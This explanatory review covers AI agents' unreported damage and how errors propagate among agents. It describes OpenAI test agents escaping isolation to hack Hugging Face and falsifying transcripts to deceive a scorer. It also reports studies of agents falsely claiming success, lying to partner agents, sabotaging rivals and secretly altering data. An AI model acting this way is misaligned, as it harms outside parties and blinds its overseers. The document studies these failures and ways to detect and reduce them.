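In the largest documented case, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in July 2026. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

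Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

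The table combines the dates in the two reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for each other on a shared server during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A monitor raised an alert; responders traced it to the test but did not stop the run |
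| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up new message boards, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitor alerted OpenAI |
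| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI found the connection, informed Hugging Face, stopped the test and went public |

Hugging Face therefore discovered the breach first. When OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's systems that was not part of the attack. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service.

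OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. The discovery was partly luck, although Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence and might have made the connection without the alert.

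OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began on 11 July, 23 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI published its first notice (2026) on 21 July.

### What the agents reported, and to whom

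No agent is known to have told anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face about the hacking. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did. The agents often noted in their recorded reasoning that hacking a real company was outside the assignment, but most continued.

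Wijk and colleagues could have missed an isolated attempt to raise the alarm. Many of their roughly 1,300 transcripts had small gaps, and they searched them largely with an AI model that they caught missing things. Also, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. These agents never submitted a final answer, where they might have mentioned what they had done. But many had been active for hours or days by then, so they had time to report it earlier.

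The agents reported their actions to each other all the time. The fuller version of the investigation, published by METR (2026), has several examples. One agent set off a false alarm on the board and reasoned that it had to correct the confusion immediately. Another posted that it had accidentally used a different agent's name and triggered an action. When Hugging Face revoked a stolen credential, an agent whose access had failed told the others on the board not to bother with that credential. So the models could give prompt and fairly accurate accounts of their own errors, but they gave them to other agents working on the same project.

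The first message on the main board also fits this pattern. After hours of work, the agent that wrote it had concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the answer. This was useful information for OpenAI, which had not meant to set impossible tasks. In its message, the agent asked the other agents for ideas.

Despite all the messages, the agents caused hidden side effects for one another. One agent asked the others to leave a shared code repository alone and later found that something had changed it, so the job it had scheduled would have run the wrong code. In its reasoning, the agent blamed a reckless or malicious participant, and it took steps to reverse the change.

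A more serious side effect began on 9 July, when one test run stored its own software in OpenAI's shared storage under the name of a trusted item. Any later run that asked for the trusted item could have received the substitute and started it automatically. As with the customer table in the first section, a system that checked only the name would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the substitute, so this part of the episode was a near miss.

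A different test went worse for OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in that test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the same storage, and used them to regain administrator control. The keys and code were enough, even though these agents ran on another model and had not taken the original steps.

### Falsified records

Some agents altered the record of their actions. They had concluded from a research paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. Hundreds of agents worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, in which the recorded result of a command was false.

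The examples the investigators saw were small trials. In one, the transcript shows a command returning "SPOOFTEST" when it should have returned "REAL". The investigators could not rule out more elaborate falsification, which would be harder to spot. Where the agents' reasoning gave a purpose, the falsification was always aimed at the automated scorer, never at a person. The agents were preparing for a scorer that would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test never checked this.

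The agents' intended audience matters when judging their behaviour, but an altered transcript misinforms any investigator who reads it. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, since OpenAI's discussion at that point is partly about training.

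### Reports that people failed to pass on

OpenAI's agents told nobody that they were using the server as a message board, but OpenAI's responders had worked it out by 27 June. A week later, after the server failed, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The repairs on 5 and 6 July concentrated on weaknesses in the server. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were leaving each other messages again.

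Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The case partly resembles that of the 97 emails at Knight Capital, except that people at OpenAI did read the warning, investigated it, and decided the test could continue.

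OpenAI did report one problem promptly. On 6 July it told JFrog, which develops the server software, about the weakness the agents had used. People who find a security flaw routinely notify the software's maker. There is no comparable routine for reporting that a group of agents has started to coordinate without permission, and the staff who noticed this in May and June may not have known who needed to be told.

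The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues cannot establish how OpenAI handled the warnings, because OpenAI set the dates they could examine and its own detection and response were outside the investigation's scope. They took no payment, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI itself, but Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July is independent evidence for the order of discovery.

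### What the cases can support

All of these cases came to light because other evidence contradicted the agent's account or filled in what it had left out. Ash's owner could look in the provider's mailbox, Lemkin could press a restore button, and Hugging Face had its own logs. Side effects that nobody could check this way would be missing from the list, so the published cases probably overrepresent damage that is easy to discover, and they can't be used to estimate how much remains hidden.

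The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because Shapira and colleagues invited people to attack their agents, and OpenAI ran its test without the protections that its customers' agents have. In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This result is preliminary and comes from the company whose models were at fault. It also measures only how often agents break in, and agents could easily do that less often without becoming more likely to admit it afterwards. Measuring the two separately requires controlled experiments, in which researchers know exactly what damage an agent did and can compare it with the agent's report.

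## Why do agents leave damage out of their reports, and can training change that?

Researchers ran several controlled experiments on agents' reports in 2026. Most check the report against work the agent failed to do, because unfinished work is easier to count than damage to something outside the task. Claiming to have read a file that was never opened is different from what agent A did in the customer-table example, where it deleted 400 customers and mentioned only the duplicates. But both reports leave out something the reader needs to know.

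The experiments also help distinguish between possible reasons for the omission. The agent may never have observed the damage, or a summary may have left it out before it reached whoever needed to know. Training may have taught the model to make its work look finished. The agent may gain something by hiding the damage, or nobody may have asked it to report. The right fix depends on the reason. A clearer error message helps an agent that didn't know it had caused damage, but not one that is hiding it.

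### Damage the agent did not notice

When a tool does harm but returns "success", the agent receives no sign of damage to report. No published experiment seems to isolate this cause by giving agents such a tool and then reading their reports. The closest evidence is a small study of browser agents by one independent author.

In one study, a browser agent ran 160 times, on four tasks with two models (Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b). After each run, a separate program checked the web page against a condition that the agent had never seen. The agent failed but reported success in 91 runs, and it never reported a failure. The results varied widely by task. Each model logged in to a website successfully in all 20 attempts, but on a task that required keeping count of items on a page, the agent falsely reported success in 38 of 40 runs.

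In separate runs, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, showed how an agent can undo its own work without noticing. It logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked it. The page now offered a "Login" link, which the agent misread in its final report: "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." This model wrongly reported success in 34 of 89 login runs. Obvious failures were evidently easier to report than subtle ones. When the session was deliberately broken halfway through, so that the login page came back, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

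One person wrote, ran and checked this study, and its eight combinations of task and model are too few to estimate how often agents behave this way. The company that hosted the Llama model has since stopped offering it, so the experiments that used it will be hard to repeat.

### Claims that the agent's own record contradicts

Agents also make false claims when the correct information is in their own record of the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems. The files fit in each model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched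 in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

Only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews admitted the gap. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model (100 runs each) | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
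| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but about two-thirds of its incomplete reviews did not mention the gap. Either kind of report would cause problems for a downstream system. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their reports warned readers that the review was incomplete.

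These rates come from jobs the researchers designed to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to agents' work in general. The agents may not have kept track of what they had read, but they could have compared the list of files with their own tool calls, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

Customer-service agents also make false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 existing runs of tau2-bench, a simulation in which agents change bookings, process refunds and fix phone problems. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false claim of success, 44% ended with an admission of failure, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The recorded reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended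 to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

False claims made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Perhaps customers who can check the system bring up a failure before the agent finishes. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one telecom setting, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

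### Information lost between agents

Long jobs often pass from one session to another, and an agent that resumes the work with a fresh context depends on the earlier session's records, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The paper sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations. If agent A notices that it deleted too many rows but leaves this out of its closing notes, the next session starts with the same false belief as agent B.

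The same loss can occur while several agents are talking to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a "hidden profile" test, borrowed from research on human groups. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, while each fact that favours the right one is known to only one agent. The group can choose correctly only if the agents mention what they alone know and the others give it enough weight.

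Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of 400 discussions, while groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36%. Most groups did about as well as chance, since four people tossing coins would give the right option a majority 31% of the time if a tie counts as a miss. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the agents could evidently judge the facts, and the failure lay in the discussion.

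The published scores do not distinguish facts that an agent never mentioned from facts that it mentioned but the other agents disregarded. Only the first is a failure to report. The test also involved ordinary decisions rather than damage, which agents might be either more or less likely to mention.

Information can also be lost when agents delegate work. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of their review to subagents, helper agents that do part of a job and report back, and forbade this in a matching set of runs. Delegation increased the number of runs in which every file received some attention. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report left out the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In the Claude models, delegation increased the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading. Some main agents may have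 passed on a subagent's claim without checking it, which Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can do.

### Rewards for looking finished

Models learn during training from scores that a person or program gives their work. Suppose an agent has failed at a task and the grader reads only its final report. A report that passes as a success earns 1, a false claim that the grader catches earns 0, and an honest admission earns $a$. If the grader catches false claims with probability $p$, a false claim earns more on average than an admission whenever

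$$1 - p > a$$

If the grader catches one false claim in five, an admission must earn more than 0.8 to be the better choice. But then an agent could earn that much by doing nothing and admitting it, so it would have little reason to attempt a difficult task. Catching more false claims avoids this trade-off, but the grader must be able to see what the agent did.

Some graders give false reports an even larger advantage. Advani asked five language models to judge whether tau2-bench agents had completed their tasks. Given two failed runs, one with a false claim of success and one with an honest admission, the judges rated the run with the false claim as more likely to have failed only 18 to 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Using such a judge in training would reward a model for concealing its failures. The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now fairly old, and Advani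 did not train any models with them.

Scores that ignore the report create a milder problem because they don't penalize lying. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) observes that an ordinary benchmark gives a failed run the same score whether or not the agent lies about it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes its model o3's false claims about its actions to graders that actively rewarded attempts for looking successful.

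Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training could produce false claims even if graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, training would never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs. They did not test either explanation.

Advani's other data set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps. Among failed runs in which the agent stated a result, 88% of those on the easiest tasks falsely reported success, compared with 70% on the hardest. If agents made false claims mainly to avoid hard work, the rate would probably be higher on the hardest tasks, since claiming success takes the same effort on any task. These models were also older, but the results suggest that some false claims come from agents stopping early, even when the task isn't hard.

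### False reports that benefit the agent

An agent may also misreport because doing so helps it achieve its goal. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* with two simulated drones exploring a grid whose squares were worth between −1 and 2 points. Agent 1 could see the values and had to pass them on to Agent 2, which had no other source. Agent 2 then chose a square, and Agent 1 chose from those left. Both were instructed to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

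Agent 1 gave Agent 2 false values in all eight runs, for an average of 56% of the squares. In the example that Huang and colleagues describe, it made the best square look worse and a lesser square look better. Agent 2 took the lesser square, and Agent 1 collected the best one. Over four rounds, Agent 1 scored 8 points and Agent 2 scored 4. (The columns for true and reported values in their printed example appear to be swapped, and these totals follow the description in their text.)

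The team scored 12 in that example, which honest reports could also have produced, so checking only the team's score would not have revealed the lies. The lies were consistent with Agent 1's instructions, which let it pursue its own score whenever doing so did not lower the team's. The 56% therefore applies to an agent with a motive to lie and a partner that cannot check its reports, and it probably includes some honest mistakes.

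In an experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the task of translating a program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. The agents had no instruction to compete and did not know about each other at the start, but they soon began undoing each other's work. One Opus 4.6 agent, which was working in Rust, planned to make its version answer "typescript" to a health check, an automatic query that confirms a service is running. A rival agent's monitor, though working as intended, would then have identified the Rust version as the rival's own TypeScript version, and the rival would have gone on believing that its program was in place.

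This plan comes from the agent's recorded reasoning, and Anthropic does not say how many health checks were false. Anthropic reports that, across 120 runs for each model, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. The same agents that had hidden their damage during the conflict could describe it once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, so they already had the ability to report it.

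Pressure from people can have a similar effect to competition. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares nine models on 477 tasks, each of which adds pressure to an otherwise matching task. Misleading reports were concentrated in tasks with instructions from an authority and tasks with corrupted tools or files. Some agents claimed to have finished a task after failing it, and others left out limitations they knew about. *DecepEval* (2026) includes a cybersecurity case in which failed tool calls kept an agent from the information it needed. The agent correctly identified the failure while working, but its conclusion contradicted what it had found. The prompt was designed to induce deception, so the case is evidence that an agent can do this under pressure, but it doesn't show how often agents do.

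### When nobody asks

It is hard to find experiments that compare agents that have a way to report damage with agents that don't. The closest case comes from Anthropic's work on AI research assistants. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced the data it was supposed to use with zeros. The run appeared successful, and the model disclosed the change only when asked about it directly. Asking agents a routine question at the end of each task might therefore reveal some of what they leave out.

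However, asking agents about their work does not always produce an accurate account. Smyth and colleagues' prompts asked each agent to explain what its review had covered, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents may omit more when asked for a general description than when asked about a particular act, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

### Rewarding the report separately

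If a single score covers both the work and the report, an admission can lower it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way round this problem. The model first answers the user as usual. A further message then asks for a confession, which is a second output with three parts:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied
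- an assessment of whether it satisfied each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way.

A separate grader rewards the confession only for accuracy and completeness, and this never affects the reward for the main answer. In the earlier arithmetic, a high reward for admission gave the agent a reason to do nothing. Here, the agent still gets the full reward for its main answer only if that answer appears to succeed.

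For example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it did so in half of cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI gives no similar headline figure for false confessions, but says both kinds of error come mostly from honest confusion.

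In a further test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. This is direct evidence that training with a poor grader can make a model look more successful than it is. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI attributes this to an accurate account being easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader.

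These results leave open how much the training contributed. Members of the team have said in public discussion that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without special training, and that they chose the tests to provoke bad answers rather than dishonest confessions. They found no deliberate omissions in the model's confessions before confession training. The training may have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest, though a more thorough report would still help a downstream agent. The team did not repeat the weak-grader experiment without confession training, but they expected the confessions would have been much less accurate.

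### Other methods and later results

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) trained models to admit factual errors, then tested whether they would also admit to secret goals. In the tests, the model received an ordinary task along with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep that objective confidential. Questioning the trained models identified the hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive findings that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.) The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

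Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the share of runs with successful, undetected misbehaviour fell from 56% to 6%, with almost no false alarms. The agent makes the call without being asked, and another program can detect it immediately, whereas someone has to request and read a confession.

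Separate tests at Anthropic found less support for reserving part of a model's output for honesty. Training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate across five unfamiliar tests from 27% to 52%. But training the model to be honest in a special block of text worked no better than training it to be honest in its ordinary answers and then asking for the block. Models sometimes told the same lies in the block as elsewhere.

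OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues later tested three newer OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-5.6, in ordinary use, but the results were discouraging. The models gave misleading reports in 94% of the cases where their reviews were incomplete. These tasks differed from the ones in OpenAI's training, so that training may have helped on impossible tasks without carrying over to long but feasible ones.

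Smyth and colleagues read each agent's normal final report and did not request a confession, so their result does not refute the confessions method. A useful next experiment would be to request a confession after each incomplete review and count how many confessions disclose the gap. If most did, companies could make confessions a routine part of handing over work. For now, a downstream system that receives only the normal report benefits little from a model's tendency to confess elsewhere.

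### What an honest report can still leave out

Training can change what a model does with the information it has, but the model still can't report damage it doesn't know about. OpenAI found that almost all of the missed violations occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. The browser agent that logged itself out would probably have had the same problem, because it took the "Login" link as evidence of success. Lee and colleagues' reporting tool has a similar limit, since an agent can use it to report only acts it recognises as misbehaviour.

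Agent A, which mistook 400 live customers for duplicates, could honestly state in a confession that it had removed only duplicates. The confession's section on difficult judgements might be more useful. If A wrote there that it had treated people with the same surname and postcode as duplicates, agent B or an operator could see that the rule was too loose. A grader for agents' reports could reasonably reward such details even when the agent has no violation to admit. OpenAI's grader already rewards models for reporting uncertainties, but the published tests mainly measure whether the model admits a violation.

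A second concern is that training may eventually distort confessions too. OpenAI's explanation for its results holds only while the truth is easier to support than a lie. More capable models may be able to produce convincing falsehoods easily, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack were already altering the recorded results of their commands. A grader that relied on such a record could reward a false confession. Confessions became more accurate under OpenAI's weak grader, which is some evidence against this worry, but OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

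The company that runs a model could also unintentionally bring back the penalty for admitting damage. For example, engineers might never lower the reward for a confession but discard every version of the model that confesses often. The remaining versions might misbehave less or just admit less, and the engineers would need a measure of the damage that doesn't rely on confessions to tell which.

### Do agents report each other?

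When an agent misses damage it has caused, others working alongside it may notice. Yet no published experiment seems to measure how often agents report a peer's damage, either to a person or to the agents it affects. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to break confidentiality to protect the public good. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rewarding agents for reporting each other. An agent that flagged another's suspicious behaviour would earn a bounty if a person or an automated overseer confirmed the report. Other agents could be assigned only to watch for hidden coordination.

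The evidence from related cases is mixed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Doug warned Mira about a manipulative request, and some of the agents in Anthropic's translation experiment asked for a human to step in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face corrected each other's errors on their message board, but none is known to have alerted OpenAI. The hidden-profile results suggest that if only one agent knows about some damage, it may fail to persuade the others even if it speaks up.

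A bounty would give agents a reason to report damage, but it would also let them profit from their peers' misbehaviour. An agent might wait until a small problem became worth reporting, or provoke one. The overseer's check would catch an invented incident but not necessarily a provoked one. This would be fairly easy to study in a controlled setting. Researchers could show one agent in a group that another had deleted customer records, vary whether the witness loses or earns points for reporting it, and count both missing reports and false accusations.

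## How does one missing or false report become a chain of failures?

When nobody reports damage, the next system works from a wrong record, and later systems work from its results. How far the error spreads depends on how many systems read each result, how often they rely on it, and how often a check stops the error. Several research teams measured this in groups of agents in 2026, but nearly all tracked false statements, which cause damage outside the conversation only when a system acts on them, for example by cancelling an order.

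### How an error changes as it travels

In the customer-table example, agent A's deletions led agent B to forecast $900,000 in renewals instead of $940,000. Suppose agent C sets the customer-support budget at 10% of expected renewals, or $90,000. Agent D has already ordered $94,000 of support hours, so it reduces the order to fit the budget.

| Agent | What it reads | What it does | What is now wrong |
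|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer table | Deletes 1,000 rows | 400 live customers are missing |
| B | The customer table | Forecasts $900,000 in renewals | The forecast is $40,000 too low |
| C | The forecast | Sets a budget of $90,000 | The budget is $4,000 too low |
| D | The budget | Cancels $4,000 of support hours | Customers will wait longer for help |

The error has a different name at each step. It starts as missing rows and becomes a low forecast, then a small budget, then a cancelled order. Agent D could check the budget carefully and find nothing about customers, let alone deleted ones. (In the 2003 blackout, a silent alarm at FirstEnergy similarly became a missing warning at MISO.)

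A and D changed things outside the conversation, while B and C only produced false information. If someone restores the 400 rows, B and C can run again and correct their figures, but the support hours stay cancelled until someone reorders them. Whoever finds the original mistake therefore also needs to know which later actions depended on it.

### A simple model of spread

Call a system contaminated if it has relied on the error. Suppose each contaminated output reaches $k$ other systems. Each of them would adopt the error with probability $a$, and a check stops it with probability $d$. The expected number of newly contaminated systems is then

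$$R = k \cdot a \cdot (1-d)$$

Epidemiologists use a similar number for how many people each infected person infects. With $k = 3$ and $a = 0.8$, $R$ is $3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.2$ if checks stop half of the errors and $3 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.96$ if they stop 60%.

This small improvement has a large effect over a long chain. After ten rounds of handovers, the expected number of contaminated systems, including the original one, is about 32 when $R$ is 1.2 and about 9 when $R$ is 0.96. With more rounds, the first number keeps growing, while the second levels off at 25. To bring $R$ below 1 in this example, checks must stop more than 58% of errors. If each output reached ten systems instead of three, checks would have to stop more than 87.5%.

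These are averages, and individual chains vary a lot. When $R$ is 1.2 and the three readers adopt errors independently, about 56% of chains still die out on their own. A company could watch several errors disappear harmlessly and wrongly conclude that its checks were good enough.

An accurate incident report can raise $d$ for every reader at once. Without such a report, each reader depends on its own checks. A misleading report such as "duplicates removed" may also raise $a$, because it gives readers a reason to trust the table.

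The formula leaves out several things:

- Loops can bring an error back to the system that started it, where it may look like independent confirmation.
- A system with memory can store an error and use it again weeks later.
- Agents built on the same model may all adopt the same error or all miss it.
- A false sentence and a cancelled order count equally, although one may do far more harm.

### One planted claim in six frameworks

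Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a group of agents, using a model that includes loops and memory. A claim counts as false if it contradicts the task's correct answer or has no support in the material the agent received. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim. Repeating the claim to reject it does not count. The group has reached a false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

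If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, the model is

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the product covers every agent $j$ whose output agent $i$ reads. The number $\beta$ is the chance that one exposure leads to adoption, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Repeated exposure adds up. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and an agent reads two others that have both adopted the claim, it has a 75% chance of adopting it too.

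While few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of which agents read which, and its spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly those connections feed back into each other. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers. The closest equivalent of $R$ is $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$, because an agent that has adopted the claim keeps exposing others until it drops the claim.

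In a strict one-way chain, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the condition predicts no lasting growth. An error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data migration in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work, then ran six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in groups with a reviewer or a quality-assurance role. The notice spread one step at a time where each agent handed work to the next, and it reached nearly every agent within about three steps where agents broadcast their messages. When they fitted their model to four communication structures, $\delta$ was between 0 and 0.025,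 so agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it.

Agents normally treat their standing instructions as authoritative, so 100% is not a realistic rate for ordinary mistakes. In a separate test, a plain false claim sent as a message rarely reached the final result. The main exception was one framework on logic and calculation tasks, where the claim reached the final result in 47% of runs. When the message presented the claim as an official instruction, the claim reached the final result in at least 85% of runs on five of the six frameworks.

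The adoption rate $a$ therefore depends heavily on how authoritative the source looks. A company's customer database probably looks more authoritative to an agent than a colleague's remark, so a hidden change to the database would be especially likely to spread. Xie and colleagues did not test this, because they planted claims in text rather than altering a database.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. They cite the number of rounds with false content before someone intervened, which rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. But this number would rise with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones, so a better test would measure how often corrections succeed at each step.

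### A central agent can block errors or broadcast them

Two of the six frameworks have a central agent that assigns work to the others and collects their results. When Xie and colleagues planted the false notice with this central agent, every agent adopted it. When they planted it with a worker, only 9.7% of agents adopted it in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A worker's mistake could reach the rest of the group only through the central agent, which mostly did not pass it on.

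A company could reasonably use a central reviewer to contain its workers' mistakes, but it would then need a separate check on the reviewer. Knowing which agents communicate with each other is not enough to predict whether a false claim will reach the final result. The two frameworks have the same basic structure, but a false claim that looked like an official instruction reached the final result in nearly all runs of one and 32 to 52% of runs of the other. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the frameworks coordinate agents and route their messages.

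### The same error in every agent's input

A hidden change to a shared database differs from one agent's mistake because every agent that reads the database gets the same wrong information. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They had groups of agents answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, then repeated each run with an error added and nothing else changed. They tested six ways of organising the agents and three Qwen models.

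Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared task received the same false information, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The other agents probably helped to correct or outvote the misinformed one, which is impossible when their shared source is wrong.

The largest model was the most accurate when there was no error, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points of accuracy when all agents received one. The loss also depended on how the agents were organised. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. Feedback may not be the reason, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

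Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the effect on the whole group from measurements of individual agents. Their model, REPA, defines an error as a difference between the normal run and the altered run. It covers factual mistakes, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. The normal run does not have to be correct. In simplified form, with only one kind of error, the predicted change in the final answer is

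$$\hat{y} = z \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{\text{steps}} w$$

where $z$ is the size of the change at the source and $w$ is the fraction of it that each step passes on. Suppose an error reaches the final agent through two reviewers. If each path passes on 0.6 of the change at one step and 0.5 at the next, each contributes 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The full version uses matrices, since one kind of error can turn into another. None of the fractions can be negative, so an agent in the model can reduce an error to nothing but cannot cancel one that arrives by another route.

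REPA was good at ranking experimental conditions by how strongly errors spread. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements (1 would mean identical order), compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored intermediate steps. It was less successful at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. A company could use such a model to decide where to add a check, but not to estimate its likely losses.

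Some evidence suggests that REPA can guide repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions, which reduced accuracy from 32% to about 17%. They then restored the instructions of only one agent per workflow. When they used REPA to choose the agent, accuracy rose to about 31%.

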